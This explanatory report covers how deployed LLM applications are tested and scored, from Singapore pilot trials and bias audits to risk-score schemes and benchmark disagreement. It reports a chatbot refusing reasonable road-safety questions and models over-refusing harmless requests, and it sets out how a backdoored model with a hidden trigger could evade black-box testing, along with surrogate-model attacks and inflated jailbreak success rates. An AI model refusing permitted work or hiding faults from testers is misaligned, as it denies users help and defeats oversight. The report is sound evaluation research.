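Verify AI, another testing firm in the pilot, had to assess a chatbot that gives driving advice on a multinational insurer's public website. The chatbot draws on a public document of about 200 pages. It accepts at most 300 characters per query and stops answering after ten queries in a row. Verify AI did not know which language model the chatbot used, what guardrails the insurer had added or which passages the chatbot retrieved. Verify AI calls this "no-box" access and reserves "black-box" for cases where the tester also sees output probabilities, although most researchers would use "black-box" for both.

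According to the AI Verify Foundation, the tests used 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 questions about driving that went beyond the document, and 50,000 adversarial prompts. (Another passage gives the total as "several hundred thousand queries", which may include repeats.)

Verify AI generated the ordinary questions from the document. Software split the text into pieces of various sizes and had a language model write questions about each piece. The piece served as the reference, so no expert had to write an answer. An LLM judge compared the chatbot's answer with the text, and simple text matching checked its citation. For the adversarial prompts, Verify AI trained surrogate models to approximate the chatbot, used them to find promising attacks, and tried those on the chatbot itself.

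Many of the recorded errors were refusals. The chatbot had declined reasonable questions about road safety, and the accuracy score counted these as mistakes. Verify AI tracked refusals separately because getting no answer affects a driver differently from getting a wrong answer about a speed limit. It describes invented facts as frequent but hard to verify, because it could not see the retrieved text. It doesn't publish a rate for refusals or invented facts.

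Even with 10,000 questions, the test can't measure how often the chatbot fails drivers. The questions average 50 per page of the 200-page document, so many must be near-repeats that add little information. A language model wrote many of them, and drivers may ask about different things in different words. The trial was well suited to searching the whole document for weak spots.

The results also depended on LLM judges. Verify AI had people check the judges and used a statistical procedure to confirm their reliability, but the account omits the number of human labels and the judges' error rates, so outsiders can't correct the results for false alarms.

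### What the hours and dollars paid for

The two trials make an instructive comparison of costs.

| | Investment assistant | Road-safety chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | About 200 | 160,000 |
| Deployer's time | 16 hours | About 8 hours |
| Tester's time | 60 hours | About 38 hours |
| Direct model costs | $3.60 | Under £1,000 |
| Main source of reference answers | Samples from Unique, with expert review | The chatbot's own source document |
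| Published failure rates | None | None |

The road-safety trial had 800 times as many inputs and took 30 fewer hours. The companies reported these hours themselves, and Verify AI's figure may leave out earlier work on its software or the labels used to check its judges. Still, the number of queries clearly had little effect on how long people worked.

Of the 16 hours at Unique, technical staff spent 12 on connecting the systems and preparing data, and experts spent four on reviewing answers and creating the reference standard. QuantPi's 60 hours went on setup, execution and analysis. If an hour of work costs $60, the 76 hours cost $4,560, more than 1,000 times the model bill. At 1.8 cents per sample, the same money would have paid for model calls on about 250,000 samples. (The AI Verify Foundation doesn't say whether the $3.60 covers the assistant's own calls, the judge's calls or both,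 so the true cost per sample may be higher.)

Queries therefore did not limit the trial's size. The participants name test data as their hardest problem. Four expert hours for 100 questions is less than two and a half minutes per question, which hardly leaves time to write a good reference answer and review the chatbot's. At the same pace, 1,000 questions with one altered copy each would need 40 expert hours and about $36 in model costs. QuantPi's method of reusing stored answers would reduce the model costs but not the expert hours.

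The number of queries would matter more for some other systems. An agent that works through a long task with an expensive model might cost $25 per run. Two hundred runs would then cost $5,000, slightly more than the people cost in the Unique trial, and doing each run five times would cost $25,000. A tight rate limit has a similar effect even if queries are free. At 100 queries a day, Verify AI's 160,000 queries would take more than four years. Saving queries also matters more when a company repeats its tests every week, because it pays for most of the setup and the reference answers once but pays for the model calls every time.

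### Recruitment tools and overlapping groups

In a trial involving TÜV AI.Lab, an assurance laboratory, QuantPi also assessed a language-model-based system that recommends candidates on the recruiting platform Stepstone. The lesson, according to CORDIS's short account, is that tests of recruitment tools need datasets large and representative enough to check how the tools treat people who share several characteristics, because averages can hide unequal treatment.

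For example, a recommender might select 60 per cent of younger men and older women, but 40 per cent of older men and younger women. If the four groups are the same size, men and women both have a selection rate of 50 per cent, and so do younger and older candidates. A tester who checks sex and age separately will find no disparity.

Checking combinations quickly uses up the data, and the rarest groups in a representative dataset will have very few candidates. A tester therefore needs either a very large dataset or extra candidates from small groups, whose results must then count for less in the overall figure.

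CORDIS doesn't give the dataset's size, the groups or any result, and its source is QuantPi's own head of policy and grants. Hewlett Packard Enterprise lists a joint white paper by the three organisations, *Bias in HR*, among its material on QuantPi.

Unique and QuantPi met a more basic obstacle, since regulation prevents companies from collecting some sensitive data, such as ethnicity. Fairly AI, which tested a tool that screens job candidates for the company Mind Interview, avoided this problem by inventing the candidates. The AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025) describes how Fairly AI kept the interview answers fixed and varied the sex, the race, or both. This method works as a perturber and can easily produce equal numbers of candidates for every combination of groups. But it only detects bias in how the tool reacts to the stated sex or race. It would miss a tool that marks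 down a style of speaking common in one group, because the answers stay the same.

### What the 17 pilot cases have in common

Of the 17 applications, 12 were for employees and 5 were for the public. A human was in the loop in 12 of the 17. The AI Verify Foundation reports that the most common uses of language models were summarising text (15 applications) and retrieval-augmented generation (13).

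*Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that 13 of the 17 sets of participants called finding the right test data a major challenge. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to test public-facing applications for offensive or dangerous content. The AI Verify Foundation advises testers to expect this problem and budget for engineers and experts. It suggests historical records, simulated users and adversarial prompts as sources of data, though the last two can reveal possible failures but not how often they occur.

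In a trial that IMDA arranged separately, Singapore Airlines wanted to test a search assistant on its website that answers questions about travel. Resaro, the testing firm, used software to expand the airline's small collection of internal test questions into a set of 2,800. About two-thirds were fully synthetic, and the rest were the airline's questions altered with misspellings and synonyms. By this description, the altered questions may not be versions of the unaltered ones in the set, in which case a difference between their scores could come from the questions themselves as well as from the alterations.

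Resaro split each of the assistant's answers and its reference answer into claims and had an LLM judge compare them. Precision is the share of the assistant's claims that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's claims that appear in the answer. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the reference supports two of an answer's three claims, and the answer covers two of the reference's four, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.57. Resaro's account contains no scores from the trial and leaves repeated runs of the same question to future work.

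Almost every tester in the pilot used LLM judges, and most had people calibrate them. The AI Verify Foundation concludes that participants underestimated how much expert time they would need, from choosing the risks to interpreting the results. At Changi General Hospital, the application summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up. The foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) lists getting busy specialists to keep testing small improvements as one difficulty there.

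The hospital's tester, SoftServe, reduced its need for LLM judges by checking an intermediate step. It compared the facts the model extracted from each report with facts an expert had confirmed, then used a fixed decision tree from the medical guideline to work out what those facts implied. Ordinary software could do both steps. This works only if the application exposes its intermediate data. A buyer with only a chat window would have to judge the final recommendation instead.

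Technical access was a problem even for tests of the output. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025), about a health chatbot, reports that the stability of an application's interface affects how easily testers can run many tests. It also describes fixed or universal test sets as inadequate for applications whose context keeps changing.

### Trials since the pilot

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation turned the pilot into the continuing Sandbox in July 2025. By May 2026 the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, and the foundation presented 13 new cases that month. The foundation's *Case Study Compendium* does not list QuantPi among the testers of the 2026 cases.

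Several of the new trials tested how systems handle the variation in wording that perturbers imitate. The testing firm Vulcan examined an internal chatbot at the technology arm of the Thai bank Kasikorn in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. A bank with multilingual customers could easily overlook the mixture and the romanised Thai if its embedder only recognises standard languages.

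Resaro tested LawNet AI, which answers legal research questions for the Singapore Academy of Law. The firm repeated identical questions to measure consistency, and added typing errors, synonyms, filler words, paraphrases and changes of tone to measure robustness. Resaro warns in *Grounding Legal Research* that slightly reframing a legal question can change the correct answer, and that newer decisions can supersede older cases. It recommends giving each test question enough context to have a single clear answer. This makes grading more reliable, but it also makes the questions clearer than those hurried lawyers ask.

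Scores from different testers are still hard to compare. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that the pilot's participants wanted standards under which two testers would reach the same result on the same system. In May 2026, Singapore announced a programme to accredit AI testers, which should help buyers identify competent firms. Finding out whether those firms agree would require two of them to test the same application independently and publish their failure rates. Two testers assessed Changi Airport's chatbot in the pilot, but one wrote thousands of adversarial prompts while the other simulated different kinds of passenger, so their results could not be used to check each other.

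## From test results to risk scores

Converting results as varied as those from Changi Airport into a score out of ten or a letter grade makes them look easier to compare and gives a company's board something to act on. But someone has to decide which failures count towards the score and how much, and those decisions can change which system ranks higher.

### The steps between a failure rate and a score

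A common way to combine failure rates is to multiply three numbers for each hazard and add the results:

risk = sum over hazards of (exposure × failure rate × severity).

Exposure is how often the situation arises in use. Severity is a weight for how bad one failure is compared with others. For the bank, the whole process might look like this:

| Step | What the bank does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choose hazards | Lists wrong fees, wrong advice on loans and leaked account data | Judgement |
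| Find failure rates | Tests the chatbot on each hazard | Measurement |
| Estimate exposure | Counts how often customers ask such questions | Measurement, or a forecast before launch |
| Weight severity | Decides how many wrong fees are as bad as one wrong answer about a loan | Judgement, helped by data on costs |
| Aggregate | Adds up the results or takes the worst one | Judgement |
| Set thresholds | Decides which score rules out a launch | Judgement |

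Records of compensation payments can inform the severity weights, but no test can show how many wasted trips to a closed branch are as bad as one loan default. How to combine the results is also a choice, because adding them up lets a good result on fees offset a bad one on loans, while taking the worst result doesn't.

### How weighting can reverse a ranking

Suppose the bank tests two chatbots on 100 questions where a wrong answer could do serious harm and 100 where it would only be a nuisance.

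| | Severe tests failed | Mild tests failed | Plain average | Severe failures weighted tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 2% | 20% | 11% | 0.40 |
| Chatbot B | 4% | 5% | 4.5% | 0.45 |

B is better on the plain average. If a severe failure counts ten times as much as a mild one, A's score is 10 × 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.40 and B's is 10 × 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.45, so A is slightly better. The two scores are equal at a weight of 7.5, so B would still be better at a weight of 7, and the bank would have trouble explaining why it chose 10 instead.

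Both calculations treat severe and mild questions as equally common. If only one customer question in 100 is severe, then over 10,000 questions A would produce 2 severe failures and 1,980 mild ones, and B would produce 4 severe and 495 mild. With severe failures weighted tenfold, A's total is 2,000 and B's is 535. A is now the better choice only if the bank considers a severe failure worse than about 740 mild ones.

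The test results are also too uncertain to support A's lead. If both chatbots had the same rate of severe failures, six failures would still split at least as unevenly as 2 to 4 about two-thirds of the time. The tenfold weight magnifies this uncertainty, so the 0.05 difference between the weighted scores has a 95 per cent margin of about 0.48 either way. The bank would need more than 1,100 severe tests of each chatbot to distinguish true rates of 2 and 4 per cent reliably. The difference in mild failures, 20 against 5, is clear from the existing tests.

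### Four published schemes

*A Proposal for Evaluating the Operational Risk for ChatBots* (Pinacho-Davidson, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) turns results from the open-source tool garak into scores out of ten. Its method borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security experts use to rate software flaws. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) extends this method into a broader framework. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of a test that gives chatbots one of five grades, developed by the industry association MLCommons. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents the Systemic Risk Index, a public website that rates models from F− to A+.

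| Scheme | Main calculation | Data and results | Severity and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinacho-Davidson and colleagues | Failure rate × difficulty of the attack × industry or age of users | Scores for one university chatbot built on three models | Fixed multipliers |
| Pinacho-Davidson | None | None | Separate assessment of each application |
| AILuminate | Share of bad answers ÷ share for a reference system | Hidden prompts on 12 hazards, with results on a website | Every bad answer counts the same |
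| Systemic Risk Index | Average or worst result for each test item | 1,188 items and 18 models | Optional weight for the model's capability |

**The chatbot metric.** Pinacho-Davidson and colleagues calculate separate risks to the organisation, its users and other people. They multiply each failure rate by 1.1 if the failure happens unprompted, 0.77 if the user simply asks for it, and 0.44 if it takes an advanced technique. Another multiplier depends on the industry or, for misinformation, the users' age. The age multiplier is 0.5 for users aged 18 to 29 and 1.5 for those over 65, so the same misinformation rate produces a score three times as high for the older group.

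The university chatbot was supposed to explain regulations. Asked plainly, it wrote scam messages in 62 to 99 per cent of tests, depending on the model and its instructions. Yet its scores for risk to others were only 2.5 to 3.0, which the scheme classes as low. One version complied with 96 per cent of plain requests and 89 per cent of disguised ones, and its score of 2.9 fits this calculation:

(0.96 × 0.77 + 0.89 × 0.44) / 3 × 0.77 × 10 = 2.9.

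The paper doesn't state the division by three or the industry multiplier of 0.77, but the same calculation reproduces five of the six published scores for risk to others. A lower multiplier for difficult attacks makes sense if few people attempt them. Pinacho-Davidson and colleagues also justify it by the user's share of the responsibility, but that doesn't reduce the harm to the person who receives the scam.

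The industry ratings, which come from the cost of data breaches and from national AI policies, are also odd because they put finance and education in the lowest class, below manufacturing. The bank's chatbot would therefore get a lower score than a factory's chatbot with the same failures. Pinacho-Davidson himself later lists education, health and critical infrastructure among the fields where failures may have more severe consequences. A formula in the 2025 paper also takes the smaller of two risks to users when, according to the text, it should take the larger. For risks of 0.8 and 0.1, the score would be 1 by the formula and 8 by the text. Most of the published scores fit the text.

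The 2026 assurance framework separates severity from risk. Severity describes the model's general behaviour, including how easily a user can provoke it, while risk depends on the users, the data and the industry. A tester first examines the model as a black box and then adds knowledge of the organisation. If a bank's chatbot writes malicious code when a user presses it to, the fault is severe, but it may matter less to the bank than wrong advice about suspending loan payments, which a general test wouldn't look for. The distinction is useful, but the framework gives no formula or results, so two testers could follow it and reach different conclusions.

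In AILuminate, MLCommons divides a system's share of bad answers by that of a reference system. A ratio of up to 0.5 is rated "Very Good", up to 1.5 "Good", up to 3 "Fair" and anything higher "Poor". "Excellent" requires at most 0.1 per cent bad answers, regardless of the reference. The reference is the worse of the results from the two best-scoring small open models. A system with 1 per cent bad answers gets "Very Good" against a reference at 2 per cent, but the same system would get "Good" if the reference improved to 1 per cent.

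Ghosh and colleagues consider errors by the automatic grader the largest source of uncertainty, and report that a result's error band can span several grades. They designed the grader to miss few bad answers, so it wrongly flags many good ones. They argue that the same bias affects the reference, which largely protects the grades, but false alarms can still change a grade. If the grader wrongly flags 3 per cent of good answers, a system that truly gives 1 per cent bad answers is measured at about 4 per cent, and a reference that gives 2 per cent is measured at about 5 per cent. The ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which lowers the system's grade from "Very Good" to "Good". Even a perfectly safe system would miss "Excellent" unless people corrected the false alarms.

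For the Systemic Risk Index, Emmerson and colleagues put each test item to a model in five altered versions: four rewordings or follow-ups and one longer scenario with a role, documents and a conversation. Higher scores mean safer behaviour. Visitors to the website can view scores based on either the average over the versions or the worst result for each item. The worst-case scores are 14 to 37 points lower, and the models rank differently. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both average 72, but Llama's worst-case score is 36 and Gemma's is 50, because Llama behaved badly in at least one version of more items.

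Some of the fall is simple arithmetic. If a model behaves safely 90 per cent of the time regardless of the version, it averages 90 per cent but behaves safely on all five versions of an item only 59 per cent of the time. Adding more versions would lower the worst-case score further, so worst-case scores are comparable only if they use the same number of versions. Rewriting an item can also change what it tests. A human rater compared 96 altered items with the originals and found that 83 per cent still tested the same harm, but only four of the eight paraphrased items about manipulation did.

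Visitors can also include capability, on the view that a more capable model can do more damage. For a safety score *s*, a capability score *c* and a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the combined score is

*s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*.

If *w* is zero, a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 50 ranks above one with scores of 60 and 10. At *w* = 0.5, their overall scores are 63 and 73, and the less capable model ranks higher. No experiment can determine which setting is right, so letting visitors choose is reasonable.

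### Whether different tests agree

Different safety benchmarks often rank models in different orders, which suggests that safety is not a single quality. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. They grouped benchmarks meant to measure the same thing and correlated their model rankings, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. Rankings usually agreed within groups such as knowledge and reasoning. Among benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content or avoiding bias, correlations were often near zero or negative.

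In one analysis, tests scored by an LLM judge ranked models similarly to each other. Once the scoring method was known, knowing whether two tests shared a subject didn't help predict whether their rankings would agree. BBQ, a popular bias test, asks questions such as which of two people is strong when the text doesn't say. Its accuracy score correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, probably because a model can answer wrongly through poor reasoning as well as bias. A company that reports only this score may therefore be reporting mostly on its model's reasoning.

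The same benchmark can give different results when different teams run it. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier benchmarking project. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, where the two teams' prompts led to differently formatted answers. The comparison covered only three models, so both figures are rough.

Tests of AI agents agree with each other no better. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 models on four benchmarks and found that agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, no more than random rankings would produce. For small language models, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that rankings varied widely across three safety tests but were steadier on two others, partly because those two used shorter, simpler prompts.

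Small samples of models can also create a false pattern. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), scores on two agent benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but +0.02 across 18. The paper also shows how a poor metric can distort a ranking. In one benchmark, models identify unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. A rule that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69, higher than five real models, because F1 gives no credit for recognising safe behaviour.

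Desai and colleagues say safety may consist of several separate qualities, so weak agreement between tests doesn't prove that the tests are bad. For example, a model that refuses more harmful requests also tends to refuse more harmless ones. If the qualities are separate, the bank can't use a good score on one test in place of another, and an average over several tests depends heavily on which ones it includes.

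### When attack success rates are comparable

Many security tests report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack got the system to comply. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of these rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They say a comparison is valid only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and measure those quantities accurately.

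Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported a success rate of 89 per cent for a new attack and 31 per cent for an older one. The new attack counted as successful if any of 392 answers was harmful, while the older one had a single answer per request. A request with a 1 per cent chance of working on each try has about a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Repeating a request can therefore look like a sophisticated attack. When they asked an older Llama model the same unaltered questions 50 times each at a high temperature, it complied at least once with 83 per cent of them. The best of 17 specialised attacks in another study had reached 88 per cent on that model, although with a slightly different judge.

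The requests may not be harmful either. One set included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of that set's ten requests about political activities clearly broke the policy behind the test, and two clearly didn't. A system that helpfully answers harmless requests gets a worse score.

Attack success rates can also mislead because a judge may make different mistakes on different systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the answers from each, but the measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system. The Systemic Risk Index would benefit from this check, because its two judges come from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models also have its five highest average scores.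 The judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but Emmerson and colleagues don't report this separately for each model.

Attacks are still useful for finding faults, because one harmful answer proves that a harmful answer is possible, however many tries it took. The bank needs comparable rates only if it wants to rank chatbots or measure improvement.

### What EU law asks for

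Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no minimum scores. Their instructions must state the accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. A chatbot that explains bank fees probably isn't high-risk, but software that assesses a person's creditworthiness or screens job applicants generally is. An amendment changed the start date for the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

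Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce systemic risks, meaning risks that could spread widely through society. The Systemic Risk Index takes its four categories from the EU's code of practice for these providers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Emmerson and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify which tests would provide meaningful evidence about these risks, and they don't present their ratings as proof of compliance.

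Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in such details. A company that follows one can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In an undated CORDIS article, QuantPi's Lukas Bieringer describes these standards as "missing to date". He thinks the main thing companies cannot produce is technical evidence that would satisfy an auditor. QuantPi sells software for producing such evidence, so he has an interest in that view, but the law's lack of detail supports him. Until the standards are published, a company has to choose its own tests and thresholds and defend them.

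### What tracing a score back can establish

QuantPi addresses this through traceability, the principle that every summary must rest on the same body of test evidence. If the bank's board sees a score of 0.45 for chatbot B, a director should be able to find the four severe failures behind it. Traceability exposes arithmetic mistakes and keeps the legal department and the data scientists from working with different figures.

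Traceability can conflict with other aims. MLCommons keeps secret how AILuminate combines its graders' verdicts, because developers could otherwise tune their systems to get a perfect score. An outsider therefore can't trace a grade all the way back to the system's answers.

The bank could document every step from four failures to 0.45 and still have an invalid score if it chose the wrong questions or an arbitrary weight. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a test that counts an answer as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could trace and reproduce that score, but it wouldn't measure safety.

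People who can follow a score may also misjudge its limits. Emmerson and colleagues let 21 people explore their website, where each rating links to the benchmarks behind it. Twenty said they understood what a score represents, but only ten said they understood what it does not represent. The bank could help its board by recording who chose each weight and the value at which it would change the decision. With equal numbers of severe and mild questions, that value is 7.5 for the two chatbots.

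## What input and output alone cannot show

Tracing a risk score back to the failures behind it reveals nothing about failures that the tests never provoked. Sending more questions exposes some of these, but others can depend on circumstances that rarely occur in the tests. A system can also cause harm while producing a good answer, and the answer alone won't show it.

### A fault that is rare in tests and common in use

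*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses systems with a hidden switch. Certain inputs, called triggers, turn the switch on and make the system fail more often. Triggers make up a share *ε* of test inputs and a larger share *δ* of inputs in real use. The theory assumes that the tester sees only outputs and has no sample of real use. It also assumes that a faulty system answers exactly like a safe one except on triggers, where it answers completely differently.

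The first result concerns a tester who draws *m* questions at random from the test inputs and then estimates the failure rate in real use. For at least one of the two systems, safe or faulty, the expected error of the estimate is at least

(*δL*/4)(1 − *ε*)ᵐ,

where *L* is the difference between the failure rates on triggers and on other inputs. The factor (1 − *ε*)ᵐ is the chance that all *m* questions miss the triggers. When they do, both systems have given the same answers, so any estimate will be well off for one of them.

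Suppose one in 1,000 of the bank's test questions concerns student accounts. After an advertising campaign, 20 per cent of real questions do, and the chatbot gets all of those wrong and everything else right. With 240 test questions, there is a 79 per cent chance that none concerns student accounts. The formula gives an error of at least 3.9 percentage points, but the best a tester can do for both systems is to estimate a failure rate of 8.8 per cent after a clean test, which gives an expected error of 8.8 points for either system. With 3,000 questions, the formula gives only 0.25 points, because the test has a 95 per cent chance of including a question about student accounts, as in the zero-failure calculation described earlier.

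A tester who chooses each question after reading the earlier answers might be expected to do better. For this case Srivastava scatters the triggers over all possible inputs with a random function, so that no topic, wording or previous answer hints at where they are. Every new query then has the same chance *ε* of hitting one, and the expected error is at least

(*εL*/4)(1 − *mε*).

With the bank's numbers, this is about 0.02 percentage points, which hardly matters. Triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in real use as in the tests, so *ε* replaces *δ* in the formula. The result therefore doesn't show that a tester who adapts will miss a large risk. In the student-account example, a tester who thinks to ask about student accounts finds the fault with one query. The proof also assumes that customers' questions are spread over far more inputs than the tester can send, since otherwise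 the bank could try them all.

Srivastava uses a trapdoor one-way function to hide a large risk from an adaptive tester. Such a function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. The model misbehaves only when an input carries a matching code, and someone who holds the key attaches such a code to every real input. The system therefore misbehaves all the time in use, while a tester with realistic computing power can do no better than guess whether it is safe. The argument depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it fails if the tester can compute the function. This scenario is sabotage rather than an ordinary fault, and a bank could defend itself by sending its tests through the same channel as customers' messages, provided that the saboteur can't tell them apart.

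### What a probe inside the model would change

A white-box tester can use a probe, a small program that reads the model's activations and reports whether the hidden switch is on. Srivastava measures a probe's quality, *γ*, by Youden's *J*, described earlier for LLM judges. To estimate the failure rate in real use to within *r*, except with probability *η*, it is enough to have

18 ln(12/*η*) / (*γ*²*r*²)

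inputs from real use and as many from the tests. The share of triggers in the tests doesn't appear in this formula, so the rarity that defeated the black-box tester seems to have stopped mattering. For a perfect probe, a tolerance of five points and 95 per cent confidence, the number is about 39,500 of each.

The comparison is unfair, however, because only the white-box tester receives samples of real use. The inequality used in Srivastava's proof implies that a black-box tester with random questions from real use would need to grade only about 740 answers for the same guarantee, so in this setting having real questions helps more than having access to the model's internals.

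The correction for an imperfect probe also contains a mistake. Suppose triggers make up 10 per cent of inputs, the system always fails on them and never on anything else, and the probe is right 90 per cent of the time. The formula then gives a failure rate on triggers of 56 per cent, when it should be 100. The basic idea is still sound, and a probe could be useful for monitoring live traffic or for systems whose answers are hard to grade.

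### Worst cases and ordinary systems

Srivastava acknowledges that his bounds concern worst-case models and don't imply that trained models typically contain such a switch. The assumption that a faulty system shows its fault only on triggers is especially strong. A chatbot that misunderstands student accounts will probably also make mistakes about youth accounts, and a tester who notices those mistakes can investigate further.

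His two everyday examples are a language model tested on few toxic messages and a self-driving car tested in little snow. In both, the test conditions differ from the conditions of use, but nothing is concealed, and a tester who knows about the snow can test the car in it. If the bank draws its 240 questions at random from what customers actually ask, *ε* equals *δ*, and the first bound can't exceed 0.04 points whatever the trigger is. Ordinary sampling error remains and is much larger. This protection lasts only as long as customers keep asking the same mix of questions, so a new product or an advertising campaign is a reason to draw a new sample.

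The theory therefore gives most buyers little reason to distrust output tests on representative questions, but it also shows that passing them doesn't prove that no one has deliberately hidden a fault.

### Bias that a stated gender did not reveal

Evidence from real models points to a more common problem, which is that a perturber may change the right property in an ineffective way. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, compared ordinary black-box bias tests with a method that alters the model's internal state. They used six open models with about seven or eight billion weights each, three general and three trained for law, finance or medicine, on four simulated decisions:

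- Courts: convict or acquit a defendant, or choose between life and death sentences, from a transcript of the defendant's words in African American Language or mainstream English.
- Credit: rate 1,000 German loan applicants as good or bad risks.
- Admissions: admit or reject a student based on grades, activities, recommendation letters and first name.
- Medicine: answer exam questions about patients of different gender or ethnicity.

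The black-box baseline changed the text, for example by giving the loan applicant's gender as female or male, and compared the average results. The white-box method leaves gender out of the text. It first finds a steering vector **v**, a direction in the model's activations that separates texts the model associates with women from texts it associates with men. For each input it then replaces the activations **h** with

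**h**′ = **h** − *ρ***u** + *λ***v**,

where **u** is a vector of length 1 in the same direction and *ρ* is the amount of gender signal already present. The subtraction makes the input neutral, and *λ* adds a chosen amount of signal, from −1 (male) to 1 (female). The bias score is the slope of a straight line fitted to the model's outputs as *λ* increases.

The table shows the credit results in percentage points. A negative number means that the model predicted bad credit less often for women.

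| Model | Gender stated | Strongly gendered names | Steering, two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 and −4.8 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 and −0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 and −1.8 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 and −2.2 |

(The paper swaps two of Qwen's figures, −1.3 and −1.8, between tables, so its row is uncertain.)

The baseline missed most of Llama's dependence on gender and got the direction wrong for Fin-Llama3, the finance model. But the names column also reports a black-box test, which a bank could have run without access to the weights. Cyberey and colleagues added this test to check whether steering had found a real bias, and first names alone recovered most of the effect in Llama.

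A black-box test would have needed carefully chosen names. When Cyberey and colleagues included names for which up to 10 per cent of bearers are of the other sex, Llama's score shrank from −4.3 to −1.3. Names can also suggest a person's age or ethnicity, so they don't isolate gender well. Adding names changed the influence of other facts, such as savings, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, while steering changed it by no more than 0.01.

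The court task produced larger disagreements. Here a positive number means that the model convicted black defendants more often.

| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Steering, two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 and 2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 and 6.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 and 1.8 |
| Saul-7B (law) | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 and 4.6 |

In the dialect test, Ministral appears almost unbiased and Saul only slightly biased, but steering suggests that race affects both models considerably. Cyberey and colleagues treat the agreement between the two steering vectors as evidence for the method, and the agreement is close for three of the models. For Saul, however, changing the vector cuts the score by three-quarters, so the figure of 19.7 deserves little weight.

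Agreement between steering vectors doesn't show whether steering or stating the defendant's race is the right test. In three of the four models, stating race had a bigger effect than steering, and in the opposite direction. A court using one of these models would get whichever effect its own documents triggered. Steering shows that the model's decision can depend on its internal representation of race, but it doesn't show how often real transcripts activate that representation. The sizes of the two effects are also not directly comparable, because a steering score depends on how the researchers scaled the vector.

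On the medical and admissions tasks, both methods mostly found differences of around a point or less. In one of the exceptions, the black-box test found a larger difference than steering did. When the admissions profile stated the applicant's race and gender, Qwen's acceptance rate was 3.2 points higher for black applicants, while steering gave differences of 0.9 and 0.1 points.

### The argument over access

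Casper and colleagues made the general case for white-box audits in 2024. As Cyberey and colleagues summarise it, output tests find only the failures that someone can build an input for, while access to weights, activations and gradients widens the search and helps explain what the auditor finds. With gradients, for example, software can search systematically for inputs that cause failures.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. They argue that a model may behave differently in every application, so no set of outputs covers its full range of behaviour, whereas examining its internals might reveal a dangerous capability whatever the setting. They list methods that need some inside access, such as using gradients to look for backdoors or reading activations to estimate how often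 a model makes things up. They also concede that a model's inherent risk is harder to judge because context matters so much. That is a reason to test the finished product as well, since a bank's customers are not harmed by a capability that its chatbot never displays.

Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work at the developer's site to limit the security risks mentioned earlier, but consider this unfeasible for now. As an alternative, they describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an evaluator run any analysis on the model without being able to copy its weights.

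The defence of black-box tests is largely practical. They are cheap, don't require vendors to disclose weights, and measure the behaviour that users meet. They also let testers compare vendors, because every system can answer the same questions. Steering lacks this advantage, since each model needs its own vector, taken from its own layer and scaled to its own activations. If one vendor's model scores 5 and another's scores 3, the difference might come from the scaling.

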